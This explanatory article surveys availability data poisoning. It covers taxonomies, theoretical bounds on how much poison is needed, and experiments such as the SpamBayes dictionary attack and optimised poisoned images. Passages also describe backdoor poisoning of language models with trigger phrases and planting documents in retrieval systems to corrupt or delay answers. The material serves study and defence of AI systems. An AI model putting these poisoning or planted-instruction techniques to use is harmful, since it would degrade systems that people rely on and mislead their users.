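# Availability poisoning: corrupting an AI system's data so that people stop trusting it

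## Poisoning to degrade and poisoning to steer

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data that an AI system learns from or looks up when it answers a question. Most research on it concerns attackers who want one particular result, such as a malware scanner that lets one family of viruses through. An attacker can also try to make a system worse at everything, so that its users abandon it. Researchers call this availability poisoning, or indiscriminate poisoning. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), date the first known poisoning attack to 2006. It degraded, as a whole, a program that generated signatures for spotting computer worms.

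### How data gets into an AI system

To build a spam filter, a developer collects emails, labels each one as spam or legitimate, and divides them into a training set and a test set. A training program runs the model on the training emails, computes a loss (a number that grows with the model's errors), adjusts the model's internal parameters to reduce the loss, and repeats. The developer then runs the trained model on the test emails, which weren't used in training, and measures the share it classifies correctly. If nobody has tampered with the test emails, that share is the model's clean accuracy. According to *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), developers who find the score satisfactory usually assume that the model will do as well on new data, and deploy it.

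This check can miss poisoning. In the process that Cinà and colleagues describe, the developer collects the data before splitting it, so poison can end up in both the training and test sets. A model that has learned a consistent falsehood then scores well on test cases that contain the same falsehood. To get a score that the poison hasn't affected, the developer needs test data from a source the attacker could not reach.

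Large language models go through more stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, mostly from the public web. Developers then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of example answers, and often train it further on people's judgements of which answer is better. An attacker can interfere at each stage. A web-scale dataset may be just a list of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker can buy some of the domains on the list and replace their content. Fine-tuning examples and human judgements come from large numbers of people, some of whom could be working for the attacker. A developer who outsources all of the training also has to trust the outside firm. If a product keeps learning from its users after release, any user can add to its training data.

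A retrieval system gives attackers another way to corrupt answers, one that doesn't involve training. It pairs a language model with a search component and a collection of documents. When someone asks for a company's net income in a given quarter, the search component finds the quarterly results, the software adds them to the model's input with the question, and the model writes its answer from both. To corrupt the answer, an attacker only needs to add a document that the search component will pick. The effect begins once the document is in the collection, and removing the document usually ends it.

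NIST mostly uses "poisoning" for attacks at the training stage. Its taxonomy calls the ability to alter retrieved documents "resource control" and covers most attacks that use it under indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read. But it also lists "knowledge base poisoning" among those attacks. The broader usage, in which data poisoning includes retrieved documents, suits a study of reliability better, because a user who gets a bad answer cannot tell whether it came from poisoned training data or a poisoned document.

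### What the attacker is trying to break

Cinà and colleagues explain the main types of poisoning with a classifier that tells dogs from parrots. In availability poisoning, the attacker might swap the labels on many training pictures, so that dogs are labelled "parrot" and parrots "dog". This shifts the boundary the model draws between the two classes, and the model makes more errors on new pictures of any kind. In targeted poisoning, the attacker plants a few examples that pull the boundary around one particular dog, so that the model calls that dog a parrot but classifies nearly everything else correctly. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a yellow sticker, to a small share of the training pictures and labels them all "parrot". The model then works normally except when a dog has a yellow sticker on it, which it classifies as a parrot.

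| | Availability poisoning | Targeted poisoning | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs that go wrong | Potentially any | A few that the attacker chose | Any that contain the trigger |
| Poison share | Often large, but 1% ruined one spam filter | Usually under 10% | Usually under 10%; far less in language models |
| Clean accuracy | Falls | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |
| Does the attacker want people to notice the failure? | Yes, if the aim is to drive users away | No | No |

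Availability poisoning often requires a large poison share, the fraction of the data that the attacker controls, but a large share isn't part of its definition. According to Zhe and Sakuma (2025), in *Beyond Full Poisoning*, backdoor and targeted attacks on classifiers poison less than 10% of the training data, while the attacks in their comparison that lower overall accuracy can need up to all of it. A broad attack has to outweigh correct examples everywhere, whereas correct examples usually don't contain a backdoor's trigger and so don't contradict it. The share also depends on how the attacker may change the data. Zhe and Sakuma note that attackers who can add new samples, or alter existing ones without limit, need a much smaller share than those who must keep every image looking unaltered. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008)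 made a filter useless by controlling 1% of its training messages.

The last row of the table needs qualifying. An attacker who wants to drive users away needs them to run into failures but needs the developer not to find the poison first, whereas an attacker who plants a backdoor wants both the poison and the failure to stay hidden. Vassilev and colleagues observe that ordinary performance metrics usually reveal availability poisoning, because the drop is large. A developer who sees the drop before release can keep the model back. The developer then loses a training run and perhaps months of work, which may be all that some attackers want, but users never see the failures. The damage reaches users only if testing misses it or it happens after testing. Retrieval systems and products that keep learning from their users are the natural targets for such an attack.

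### Integrity and availability

The usual way of sorting these attacks comes from *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), which used the example of an intrusion detector, a program that labels each event on a computer network as normal or as an intrusion. The paper places attacks on three axes. The first, influence, separates causative attacks, which change the training data, from exploratory attacks, which only probe the finished system. The second, specificity, is a continuous spectrum from targeted attacks on a single input to indiscriminate attacks on a very general class of inputs. The third is the kind of security violation. An integrity attack gets an intrusion through as normal traffic, while an availability attack causes so many errors, both false alarms and misses, that the detector becomes effectively unusable.

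This scheme already included attacks that make people give up on a tool. Barreno and colleagues wrote that an attacker might use a causative availability attack to force the administrator to switch the detector off. Every intrusion then gets through, including any that the attacker had in mind from the start, so degrading a system can be an indirect way to get one specific intrusion past it.

Specificity and violation vary independently, so errors can make a system unusable for a single person or service, a combination that is easy to overlook. Cinà and colleagues open with an example that amounts to this. A company floods people with spam that mentions a rival's name until their filters learn to discard the rival's genuine emails. The filters still work for nearly everyone else, but the rival can no longer reach its customers by email.

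NIST's 2025 taxonomy keeps both terms but broadens them. An availability breakdown is now any deliberate interference that disrupts other people's "timely and reliable access" to a system's services. An integrity violation makes the system produce outputs that match the attacker's objective. (Privacy compromise is a further category, and for generative systems NIST adds misuse, where the attacker gets round the owner's restrictions.) NIST then puts indiscriminate poisoning under availability, and targeted and backdoor poisoning under integrity. This works well enough for most cases, but it blurs the axes that Barreno and colleagues kept apart. The rival's lost emails become hard to classify, because they are both an output the attacker chose and a denial of service to one firm. Subpopulation poisoning, which corrupts a model's answers for a whole group of similar inputs, is hard to classify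 for the same reason, although the taxonomy discusses it under targeted attacks. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a longer survey that NIST drew on for its poisoning classes, keeps the axes separate. It also adds one for whether the attacker cares which wrong answer comes out, since someone who only wants to degrade a system generally does not.

All of these schemes sort attacks by their effect on the system, but two entries in ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI run by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, focus on the effect on people. *Erode AI Model Integrity* covers attackers who degrade a model's performance in order "to erode confidence in the system over time". The victim organisation then wastes money trying to repair the system and doing by hand the work it had automated. *Erode Dataset Integrity* describes poisoning part of a dataset to make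 it less useful, reduce trust in it and make its users spend resources on corrections. Despite the word "integrity" in both titles, these would mostly be availability attacks under the 2006 scheme.

The entries are useful because they separate an attack's aim, lost confidence, from its mechanism, worse performance. Whether worse performance reduces confidence depends on how people react to errors, which a definition in a catalogue cannot establish.

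### Accuracy, service, trust and reliance

An attack on reliability can make a system less accurate, make it unavailable, or lead its users to stop trusting it. Each of these can happen without the others, though discussions of poisoning often conflate them.

A system's accuracy can fall without disrupting its service or reducing users' trust. A system that gives somewhat more wrong answers than last month still responds promptly, and users who do not check its answers have no reason to trust it less.

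Poisoning can make a service unavailable without reducing its accuracy. A planted document can make a retrieval system decline to answer, even though the underlying model works as well as before. Owners can also withdraw a service themselves. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay off Twitter in 2016 after less than a day because users had taught it to produce offensive statements. A test of factual accuracy would not have detected this problem.

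An attacker could damage trust in a medical chatbot by falsely announcing that its training data contains thousands of forged studies. The chatbot would stay online and its answers would be as sound as before, but its users would have no practical way to check the claim, and some might stop believing what it tells them.

Trust, a person's belief that a system is dependable, also differs from reliance, which is how often the person follows its output. A clerk whose employer requires a tool may follow it all day without believing in it. The extra manual work in MITRE's entry is a loss of reliance, and it can happen without anyone's opinion of the tool changing, for instance when an auditor insists on a manual check. So a drop in reported trust does not establish a drop in usage, or the reverse.

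An attacker who poisons data to steer a system needs users to keep trusting it. Vassilev and colleagues note that integrity violations let attackers exploit users' trust in generative systems. If an attacker had planted a false recommendation, a second attacker who made people stop trusting the system would undermine the first.

### Two hundred wrong answers

Suppose 1,000 people each ask a question-answering system ten questions, and without poisoning it would answer all 10,000 correctly. An attacker makes 200 of the answers wrong.

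In one version, all 200 errors fall on a single topic, such as the rules for one kind of visa. The 250 questions on that topic come from 25 people who asked about nothing else. On average, each of them gets eight wrong answers out of ten, while the other 975 people get none. In another version, the 200 errors fall at random over all 10,000 questions. Each person then has about an 82% chance (0.98 to the tenth power) of getting ten correct answers. Roughly 183 people get at least one wrong answer. About 167 of them get exactly one, and only about 16 get two or more.

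If the owner's test set has the same mix of questions as real use, the system scores about 98% overall whether the errors are scattered or concentrated. A breakdown by topic shows the difference, because the system scores 20% on visa questions when the errors are concentrated there and about 98% when they are scattered. If the test set contains no visa questions, the system gets a perfect score despite the concentrated attack.

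Real systems make mistakes even without poisoning, which makes poisoning harder for the owner to detect. If the clean error rate is 5% and poisoning raises it to 7%, the owner expects 10 errors on a test of 200 questions and sees about 14. A clean system would make 14 or more errors by chance about one time in eight. A test of 10,000 questions would show about 700 errors where the owner expected 500, far more than chance would explain.

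The effect on users depends first on whether they can recognise a wrong answer. If they can, the 25 people who receive the concentrated errors may well conclude that the system is useless for visas. If those errors all favour an answer the attacker chose, this is targeted poisoning. If they are wrong in no particular direction, it is closer to what Barreno and colleagues described as making a system unusable for one service. The scattered errors reach seven times as many people, but most of them see only one mistake in ten answers, which looks like ordinary software error. For the average person to see two, the attacker would need 2,000 wrong answers, and the owner's test would then show 80% accuracy. Errors frequent enough to put off most users are usually frequent enough for a decent test to catch, so an attacker would do better to pick errors that users spot at once and the test doesn't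 cover.

### Cases on the boundary

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, using as few as 250 poisoned documents. They followed earlier work in calling this a denial-of-service attack, but its mechanism is that of a backdoor. The models behaved normally without the trigger, the attacker in the scenario wants to stay covert, and standard evaluations can miss the problem. The attack would become availability poisoning only if ordinary users often typed the trigger, or if an attacker could insert it into the text they submit. The tiny share of poisoned data required would then matter a great deal.

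Zhe and Sakuma use "availability attack" narrowly, to mean altering one's own data so that models cannot learn from it. The "attacker" publishes images with imperceptible changes, and the "victim" is whoever trains on them without permission. *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* (2026) has the phrase in its title and cites several papers on such unlearnable images. The mechanism is the same as in the poisoning discussed here, since the resulting model does badly on ordinary inputs, but the aim is to protect the data, and nobody need be relying on the model. These experiments are therefore good evidence about how corrupted data lowers accuracy, but they provide little evidence about campaigns to discredit a working service. NIST uses "availability attack" far more widely, for attacks that use data, hidden instructions or only queries to a finished system, so two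 papers with the phrase in their titles may have very little in common.

Some poisoning slows a model down without making it less accurate. Cinà and colleagues describe attacks on the training process that raise a model's energy use and delay its answers while its accuracy stays the same. Unlike a model damaged by most indiscriminate poisoning, this one passes an accuracy test, so an outside firm that trained it for a client could deliver it without raising suspicion. NIST lists energy-latency attacks under availability. They cancel the savings that hardware and software optimisations normally bring, but NIST describes them as carried out through queries, without touching the training data. An attacker can do something simpler to a retrieval system by planting a text that tells the model to carry out a long, pointless task before it answers. Slowdown attacks count as availability poisoning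 when the attacker works through the data and the delay affects users in general. Because accuracy tests miss them, an owner has to measure response times and energy bills to catch them.

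## What theory says about how much poison is needed

Nelson and colleagues ruined a spam filter by poisoning 1% of its training messages, while some attacks on image classifiers have to alter nearly the whole dataset. Theory explains part of this difference. It gives a minimum for the damage a worst-case attacker can do to any learner, and a maximum for the damage to certain simple models. It also relates the amount of poison an attacker needs to the amount of data needed to learn the task. Most of this theory concerns small classifiers, so it applies only loosely to large language models.

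### The attacker's problem as a formula

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, treat poisoning as a game in which the attacker moves first. The attacker picks a set of poisoned examples, the developer trains on clean and poisoned examples together, and the attacker wants the resulting model to do as badly as possible on clean data:

maximise L(V, ŵ) over P, where ŵ is the w that minimises L(D ∪ P, w)

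D is the clean training set, P is the poison, and L(S, w) is the loss of a model with parameters w on a dataset S. Training on D and P together produces the parameters ŵ. The attacker usually can't access the developer's real test set, so they estimate the harm on a set of clean examples, V. A budget limits the size of P, for example to 3 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones. Many papers count poison relative to the clean data like this. As a share of the whole training set, 3 per 100 is 2.9%, and 100 per 100 is 50%.

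The formula has two levels because the attacker's maximisation contains the developer's minimisation. To improve a poisoned example, the attacker must know how a small change to it would move ŵ, and how that move would change the loss on V. If the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley, the attacker can calculate the movement of ŵ exactly from the conditions at the bottom. A neural network's loss has many valleys, and the one where training ends depends on the random starting point and the order of the examples. The attacker would in principle have to retrain the network after every adjustment, so attackers approximate, for instance by following only a few steps of training. Many older methods also craft poisoned examples one at a time, which is far too slow when an attack uses thousands, so Lu and colleagues trained a second network to produce them all at once.

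Nobody can compute the strongest possible attack on a neural network exactly, so a weak result from the best known attack doesn't show that a network is safe. With 3 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones, the 2022 attack lowered one image classifier's accuracy by less than 6 points. A year later, *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) reported a method that lowered the accuracy of the same kind of classifier by almost 14 points. Proofs that cover every possible attack don't depend on which attacks are known.

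### A floor under the damage

The oldest general result comes from Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. In their model, an adversary supplies each training example with probability b, and the rest are clean. The adversary can choose any example, has unlimited computing power and knows the learner's internal state. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can then guarantee an error rate below b/(1 − b) on clean data.

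The proof in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) needs only two distinct inputs. Suppose a spam filter's training set holds 1,000 emails and the attacker supplied 100 of them, so b is 10%. Of the 900 genuine emails, 100 are copies of a newsletter and 800 are copies of a message that is certainly legitimate. The developer doesn't know whether the newsletter is spam and relies on the data to find out. If it is legitimate, the genuine copies are labelled "legitimate" and the attacker adds 100 copies labelled "spam". If it is spam, the genuine copies are labelled "spam" and the attacker adds 100 labelled "legitimate". The developer sees the same data in both cases, with 100 copies under each label. Whichever label the filter learns will be wrong in one of the cases, and the filter will then misfile 100 of every 900 genuine emails, or 11.1%. Collecting more emails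 doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same.

In general, if the newsletter makes up a fraction e of the clean data, the attacker gets a tie when b = (1 − b)e, so e = b/(1 − b). This is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. The ratio is 1.01% when b is 1%, 3.09% when b is 3%, and 11.1% when b is 10%.

These figures apply to learners that always give the same answer to the same input. A filter that flips a coin whenever it sees the newsletter is right half the time in both cases. In *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, Blanc (2026) constructed randomized learners with a guaranteed error of about half of b/(1 − b), which is 0.51%, 1.55% and 5.6% for the same three shares. No learner can guarantee less than that. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) gives the same halved limit and notes that it holds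 regardless of the number of examples or the computing time. An attacker who can replace clean examples, and not just add bad ones, is more dangerous because each replacement also removes correct evidence. Blanc puts the limit in that case at 2b for learners with fixed answers.

These results describe the worst case across tasks. On some task, 3% poison forces about 3% error, but on most tasks the same poison may do much less. The attacker in the example needed an input that was common enough to matter and whose label the developer could learn only from copies of it. If the developer could have inferred the right label from similar emails, 100 false copies might not have been enough.

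A simple learner can also come close to the limit. Suppose some rule classifies all the clean data correctly, and the learner picks whichever rule makes the fewest mistakes on the training set. The correct rule errs only on poisoned examples, so the chosen rule can't make more mistakes than there are poisoned examples. Even if all its mistakes fall on clean examples, its error rate is at most b/(1 − b), plus a margin that shrinks as the dataset grows. To cause 20% error in this learner, an attacker would have to supply about a sixth of the training set.

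### Removing outliers

Real training programs don't usually look for the rule with the fewest mistakes, because the search takes too long. They minimise a loss that grows with how badly wrong the model is, so one extreme example can outweigh many ordinary ones. A developer can respond by discarding outliers before training. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, worked out how much damage can still get through. Let F be the set of all examples that would pass the filter, and r the number of poisoned examples per clean one. Then, for any parameters w:

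worst-case loss ≤ average clean loss under w + r × largest loss of any example in F under w

If the dataset is large, the loss on clean test data is close to the average loss on clean training data. Losses are never negative, so adding the poisoned examples' losses can't lower the total. Training minimizes that total, so it can't end up higher than it would be under w. Under w, each poisoned example adds at most the largest loss in F.

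Suppose the developer finds model parameters w whose average clean loss is 0.02, and no example that passes the filter has a loss above 0.5 under w. With 10 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones, the loss after training can't exceed 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.07. Steinhardt and colleagues used a loss under which every misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, so the model would misclassify at most 7% of clean inputs. Their algorithm searches for the w that gives the lowest upper bound. It also builds an attack as it searches, which shows how close to that bound an attacker can get.

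They tried this with a filter that removes examples too far from the average of their class, and assumed that it uses the true averages. On two image tasks, telling handwritten 1s from 7s and dogs from fish, the ceilings on error were 7% and 10% even with 30 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones. On film reviews, 3 per 100 raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain almost 90,000 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film, so an attacker can make many harmful reviews that are close enough to the average to get through the filter.

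A real developer has to estimate the averages from data that may already contain poison, which greatly weakens the protection. With 30 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones, the error on the digits rose to 40%, because the poison pulled the averages, and therefore the filter, towards itself. At 5 per 100 or fewer, both image tasks were still safe. The ceiling also depends on the filter keeping important clean examples and on the loss being convex. A neural network's loss is not convex, so an attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum, and the ceiling would no longer hold.

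### Which datasets resist

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, asked why the same attacks ruin some datasets and barely affect others. They studied linear classifiers, which add up an input's weighted features to get a score, then compare it with a cut-off. They proved a ceiling much like the one above and identified three properties that matter: the gap between the two classes' average scores, the spread of scores within each class, and the reach of the poison (the range of scores that permitted examples can have).

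The simplest case, in which each input is one number and the two classes follow bell curves with the same spread, has an exact solution. The most damaging attack puts all its poison at the extremes of the permitted range, with the wrong labels. If the attack is strong enough, the classifier reverses its labels, so its accuracy and error rate swap. A weaker attack only moves the cut-off between the classes. Moving it by one standard deviation raises the error from 0.1% to 1.1% if the class averages are six standard deviations apart, but from 16% to 26% if they are two apart, because far more inputs then lie near the cut-off.

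Suya and colleagues ran four leading attacks on real datasets, with 3 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones and no filter. The table gives the most damaging result for five of the datasets.

| Task | Clean error | Error added (points) | Gap ÷ spread | Gap ÷ reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 6s and 9s | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Incomes from census records | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
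| Handwritten 4s and 9s | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogs and fish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron emails (spam or not) | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

A classifier that already makes many mistakes isn't necessarily easy to poison. The income classifier was wrong a fifth of the time before poisoning, but poisoning lowered its accuracy only slightly. The pattern is a correlation across seven datasets, and Suya and colleagues don't claim to have shown that these properties cause the differences. Their measures also didn't explain the results when they compared neural networks of different designs.

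On the Enron emails, each percentage point of poison added about ten points of error, whereas it would have added about one for a learner that picks the rule with the fewest mistakes. That guarantee doesn't cover this classifier, whose loss grows with the distance from the cut-off, so a few extreme emails can move the cut-off a long way. The version of the data that Steinhardt and colleagues used also has fewer training emails (4,137) than distinct words (5,166), so a rule that fits the training emails may still do badly on new ones.

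### Reaching a chosen set of parameters

An attacker can also choose a corrupted set of parameters in advance and look for poison that makes training end there. Lu and colleagues calculated in 2023 how much poison this takes. Each training example pulls the parameters in the direction that would reduce its own loss, and training has converged when all the pulls cancel out. At the chosen parameters, therefore:

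average pull of the clean data + r × average pull of the poison = 0

In least-squares regression, which predicts a number and penalises the square of the error, an extreme enough example can exert any amount of pull on the model's parameters. If the inputs are unrestricted, any nonzero amount of poison can therefore produce any parameters. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, limits the pull that is useful to the attacker. To hold the parameters in place, the attacker needs examples that the corrupted model classifies correctly, and once the model is confident about such an example, making it more extreme weakens its pull.

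The cap implies a minimum amount of poison. Let w be the parameters the attacker has chosen, and s the rate at which the clean loss would fall if all the parameters in w shrank by the same proportion. The attacker needs at least s/0.28 poisoned examples per clean one. With fewer, no poison can make training converge to w. For example, if s is 0.028, the minimum is 10 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones. If s is negative, there is no minimum. The threshold is high for a model that is confidently wrong, because shrinking its parameters would reduce the clean loss quickly. It can be much lower for a model that has the same accuracy but is less confident in its wrong answers.

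The threshold thus applies to one exact set of parameters, and an attacker who only wants a bad model can settle for others. Lu and colleagues calculated thresholds of about 100 to 250 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones for corrupted parameters of several image classifiers. They used the two-class formula, although the proven minimum for ten classes is about four times lower. Yet for logistic regression on handwritten digits, 10 per 100 caused nine tenths of the accuracy loss that the exact parameters would have caused. For neural networks, the threshold is only a minimum, and exceeding it doesn't guarantee success.

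### The lethal dose conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit on poisoning that doesn't depend on the type of model. Suppose the most efficient possible learner needs n clean examples to get a particular test input right. The conjecture is that no defence using N training examples can then tolerate more than about N/n poisoned ones on that input. This limit leaves out a constant factor, which can matter a lot in practice. The conjecture assumes that the attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and can delete examples as well as add them.

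Intuitively, if a task takes s clean examples to learn and one example in s is poisoned, a sample of s examples will contain one poisoned example on average. Kearns and Li had used the same idea to help the learner, with a general method that trains repeatedly on small samples in the hope that one of them contains no poison. The method tolerates a poison share of roughly log(s)/s, according to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*.

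Wang and colleagues support the conjecture by comparing two possible worlds in which the test input has different correct labels. Let δ be the largest difference between an event's probabilities in the two worlds. A learner needs on the order of 1/δ examples to tell the worlds apart, while an attacker has to change a fraction δ of the dataset to make data from one world look like data from the other. When δ is small, the learner therefore needs a lot of data, and the attacker needs to poison only a small fraction of it.

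They proved the conjecture for three simplified kinds of task. In one, the labels of different inputs are unrelated, so the learner can only memorise them. For example, a dataset of a million examples might state 10,000 unrelated facts 100 times each. A learner has to see around 10,000 examples before any given fact is likely to come up, so n is about 10,000. The conjecture then gives a lethal dose of around 100 examples for that fact, which equals the number of true statements of it but is only 0.01% of the dataset.

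### Why spoiling everything should cost more

The 100 false statements that overturn one of these facts don't affect the other 9,999. To overturn half of the facts, the attacker would need 500,000 false statements, a third of the enlarged dataset. The Kearns and Li formula gives the same answer, since b/(1 − b) is 50% when b is one third. In both calculations, the attacker has to match every clean example that contradicts the poison. An attacker planting a backdoor doesn't have to do this, which fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of documents needed to plant one stayed nearly constant as models and datasets grew.

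Suya and colleagues argue that the lethal dose conjecture probably overstates the power of broad attacks that only add data. The conjecture gives a separate dose for each test input, but a broad attacker has to use one set of poison against all of them, and poison that works on one input may not affect another. On a standard set of 50,000 training images, a defence that trains separate models on partitions of the data couldn't guarantee a single correct prediction against 250 poisoned images, or 0.5% of the set. The strongest attack they knew of used six times as much poison against an undefended network and only lowered its accuracy from 95% to 81%. They think an undiscovered attack is unlikely to close that gap, though they can't rule it out.

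A broad attack needs less poison when a model uses the same parameters for many inputs. A linear spam filter has one weight per word, so poison that shifts the weights of common words affects nearly every email. This helps explain the Enron result and why Nelson and colleagues needed only 1% poison. The expectation that a broad attack takes more poison than a narrow one is therefore most reliable for systems that store many separate pieces of knowledge, and no theorem extends it to every model.

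### Web-scale language models

Most of these results assume a fixed dataset that the attacker knows. But developers of large language models crawl the web repeatedly, filter the text, remove duplicates and mix sources in proportions they often keep secret, so attackers can't tell what share of the training text their pages will make up. Removing duplicates also weakens any attack that relies on repetition.

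The attacks on neural networks assume a known training method as well. Lu and colleagues list this as a limitation, noting that most existing attacks, including their own, rely on a fixed model design and access to the clean data. A language model also goes through fine-tuning after pretraining, on data the attacker may have no access to. Not knowing the data or the training method makes an attack harder than the theory suggests.

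The reachability threshold also assumes that training continues until the pulls cancel. Developers usually stop pretraining when they have used up their computing budget, often after the model has processed most documents only once or a few times. The pulls may not cancel by that point, and documents processed late in training may count for more than early ones. The amount of poison actually needed could therefore be higher or lower than the formula gives.

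The Kearns and Li limit carries over better to language models, because it depends on what any learner could infer from the data, however it is trained. For a language model, b would have to be the share of the data that is still poisoned after filtering, and the limit strictly applies only to questions with one correct label. With that caution, the counting argument suggests that a topic covered by few web pages takes little poison to spoil, however large the rest of the dataset is. An attacker who wanted to discredit a chatbot would then get more from targeting thinly covered topics that many people ask about, such as a newly released product, than from degrading every answer.

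## Training experiments on classifiers and language models

Researchers have tested poisoning on systems ranging from personal spam filters to language models with 13 billion parameters. Attacks that made a system worse for everyone worked best on the oldest and simplest targets. Neural networks lost less accuracy or took far more poison to damage. The language-model experiments known for using tiny amounts of poison mostly measured a narrower kind of harm.

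### The SpamBayes attack

SpamBayes was a free spam filter that people had downloaded more than 700,000 times by 2008. It gives every word a score between 0 and 1, based on how often the word occurs in each kind of training email. Leaving aside a correction for words it has rarely seen, the score is:

score = share of spam containing the word ÷ (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate email containing it)

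SpamBayes classifies a new email by combining the scores of up to 150 of its words, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5. By default, it labels the email legitimate if the combined score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise.

Nelson and colleagues attacked the filter by sending it spam that contained an entire dictionary. When the recipient correctly marks these emails as spam and retrains the filter, it treats every word in the dictionary as stronger evidence of spam. The attacker doesn't need to falsify any labels, and only has to know which language the victim's emails are in.

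Suppose the training set has 5,000 legitimate emails and 5,000 spam emails, and the word "turbine" occurs in 10 of the legitimate ones and 2 of the spam. Its score is 0.17, so it counts as evidence that an email is legitimate. After 101 dictionary emails, its score rises to 0.91. The score of a word that occurs in 2,000 legitimate emails and 1,000 spam emails rises only from 0.33 to 0.35. The attack therefore works mainly through fairly rare words, such as names and technical terms. Nearly every legitimate email contains some of these, and SpamBayes gives them the most weight because their scores are extreme.

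Nelson and colleagues trained SpamBayes on 10,000 emails, half of them spam, from a collection based on the Enron company's email. They took the words for the attack emails from either a standard English dictionary of 98,568 words or a list of the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet discussion groups, which also included slang and common misspellings. With 101 attack emails, or 1% of the training messages, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate email. The attack barely changed how the filter classified spam. Nelson and colleagues considered an "unsure" label nearly as bad as a false alarm, since the user then has to check the email by hand.

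They argued that most users would gain nothing from keeping such a filter. Some would switch it off and others would search their spam folders for lost messages. Both groups would see more spam, which is what a spammer wants. This is the clearest early example of an attack designed to make people abandon a tool. But the experiment measured only the filter's errors and involved no users, so the prediction that they would give up is plausible but untested.

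The 1% figure is a share of messages, and the attack emails were very long. At 2% of the messages, the Usenet emails contained 6.4 times as many words as the whole original training set. At 1%, they would have made up about three quarters of all the text. Language-model studies usually measure poison as a share of the text, so comparing their percentages directly with this one would be misleading.

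Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes an earlier experiment from 2004, in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to spam and measured the filter's precision, the share of emails it called spam that really were spam. Precision fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. Nelson and colleagues turned this kind of degradation into a deliberate attack and made it much stronger. They also tried a defence that tested how each incoming email would affect the filter before training on it. In a small trial, it caught every dictionary email without rejecting any ordinary spam. It couldn't catch a version of the attack aimed at one particular future email, because that version has little effect on how the filter classifies the existing messages used for the test.

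### Adding poisoned images to a neural network's data

Neural networks proved harder to degrade. In 2022, Lu and colleagues added 3 poisoned images per 100 clean ones to two standard sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of ten kinds of object, such as cats and lorries. They compared simple mislabelling with their own method, which optimises the poisoned images. The attacker in these tests knew the training data, the network's design and the training procedure, but not the test images.

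| Task and model | Clean accuracy | With mislabelled images | With optimised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | 92.4% | 90.8% | 89.6% |
| Digits, simple neural network | 98.0% | 98.0% | 96.5% |
| Digits, convolutional network | 99.1% | 99.1% | 98.0% |
| Objects, convolutional network | 69.4% | 69.0% | 65.2% |
| Objects, ResNet-18 (a deeper network) | 95.0% | 94.8% | 89.4% |

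Mislabelled images barely affected the neural networks. The optimised images did more damage, even though they kept their correct labels. Those made for the neural networks looked much like ordinary training images, so a person checking the data might not notice them. ResNet-18 made about twice as many mistakes as before but still classified nearly nine out of ten images correctly.

The attack also took a lot of computing time. Lu and colleagues needed 162 hours on eight graphics processors to poison ResNet-18. An older method took 2,153 hours on the convolutional digit network and lowered its accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. Adding more poison made the attack only modestly more effective, and at very large amounts the loss of accuracy was far smaller than the amount of poison.

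A real attacker usually doesn't know which model the developer will train, so Lu and colleagues also tested poison on models it wasn't made for. Images designed for logistic regression lowered the accuracy of the two neural networks trained on digits by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. Images designed for the convolutional network worked about as well on the other two models as poison made specifically for them. Not knowing the developer's model may therefore matter less if the attacker designs the poison for a complex model, although this test covered only digits.

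These results date from 2022, and the same group's 2023 method more than doubled the damage to ResNet-18 with the same amount of poison. Both image datasets are tiny by current standards. In 2022, Lu and colleagues considered attacks on larger ones, such as ImageNet, to require too much computation.

### Unlearnable data

Other researchers caused much larger drops in accuracy, but they did so by altering the whole dataset. Their methods produce the unlearnable images mentioned earlier, which owners publish to deter unauthorised training. Huang and colleagues proposed one such method in 2021.

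The method makes training too easy. A computer searches for a faint change to each image that lowers a network's loss as far as possible, updates the network, and repeats the search. The changes become patterns that reveal the label. All the cats might share one invisible texture and all the lorries another. A network trained on these images can reduce its loss by detecting the textures, which is easier than learning what a cat looks like. Once the loss is close to zero, training has almost nothing left to correct. New photographs don't have these textures, so the network fails on them.

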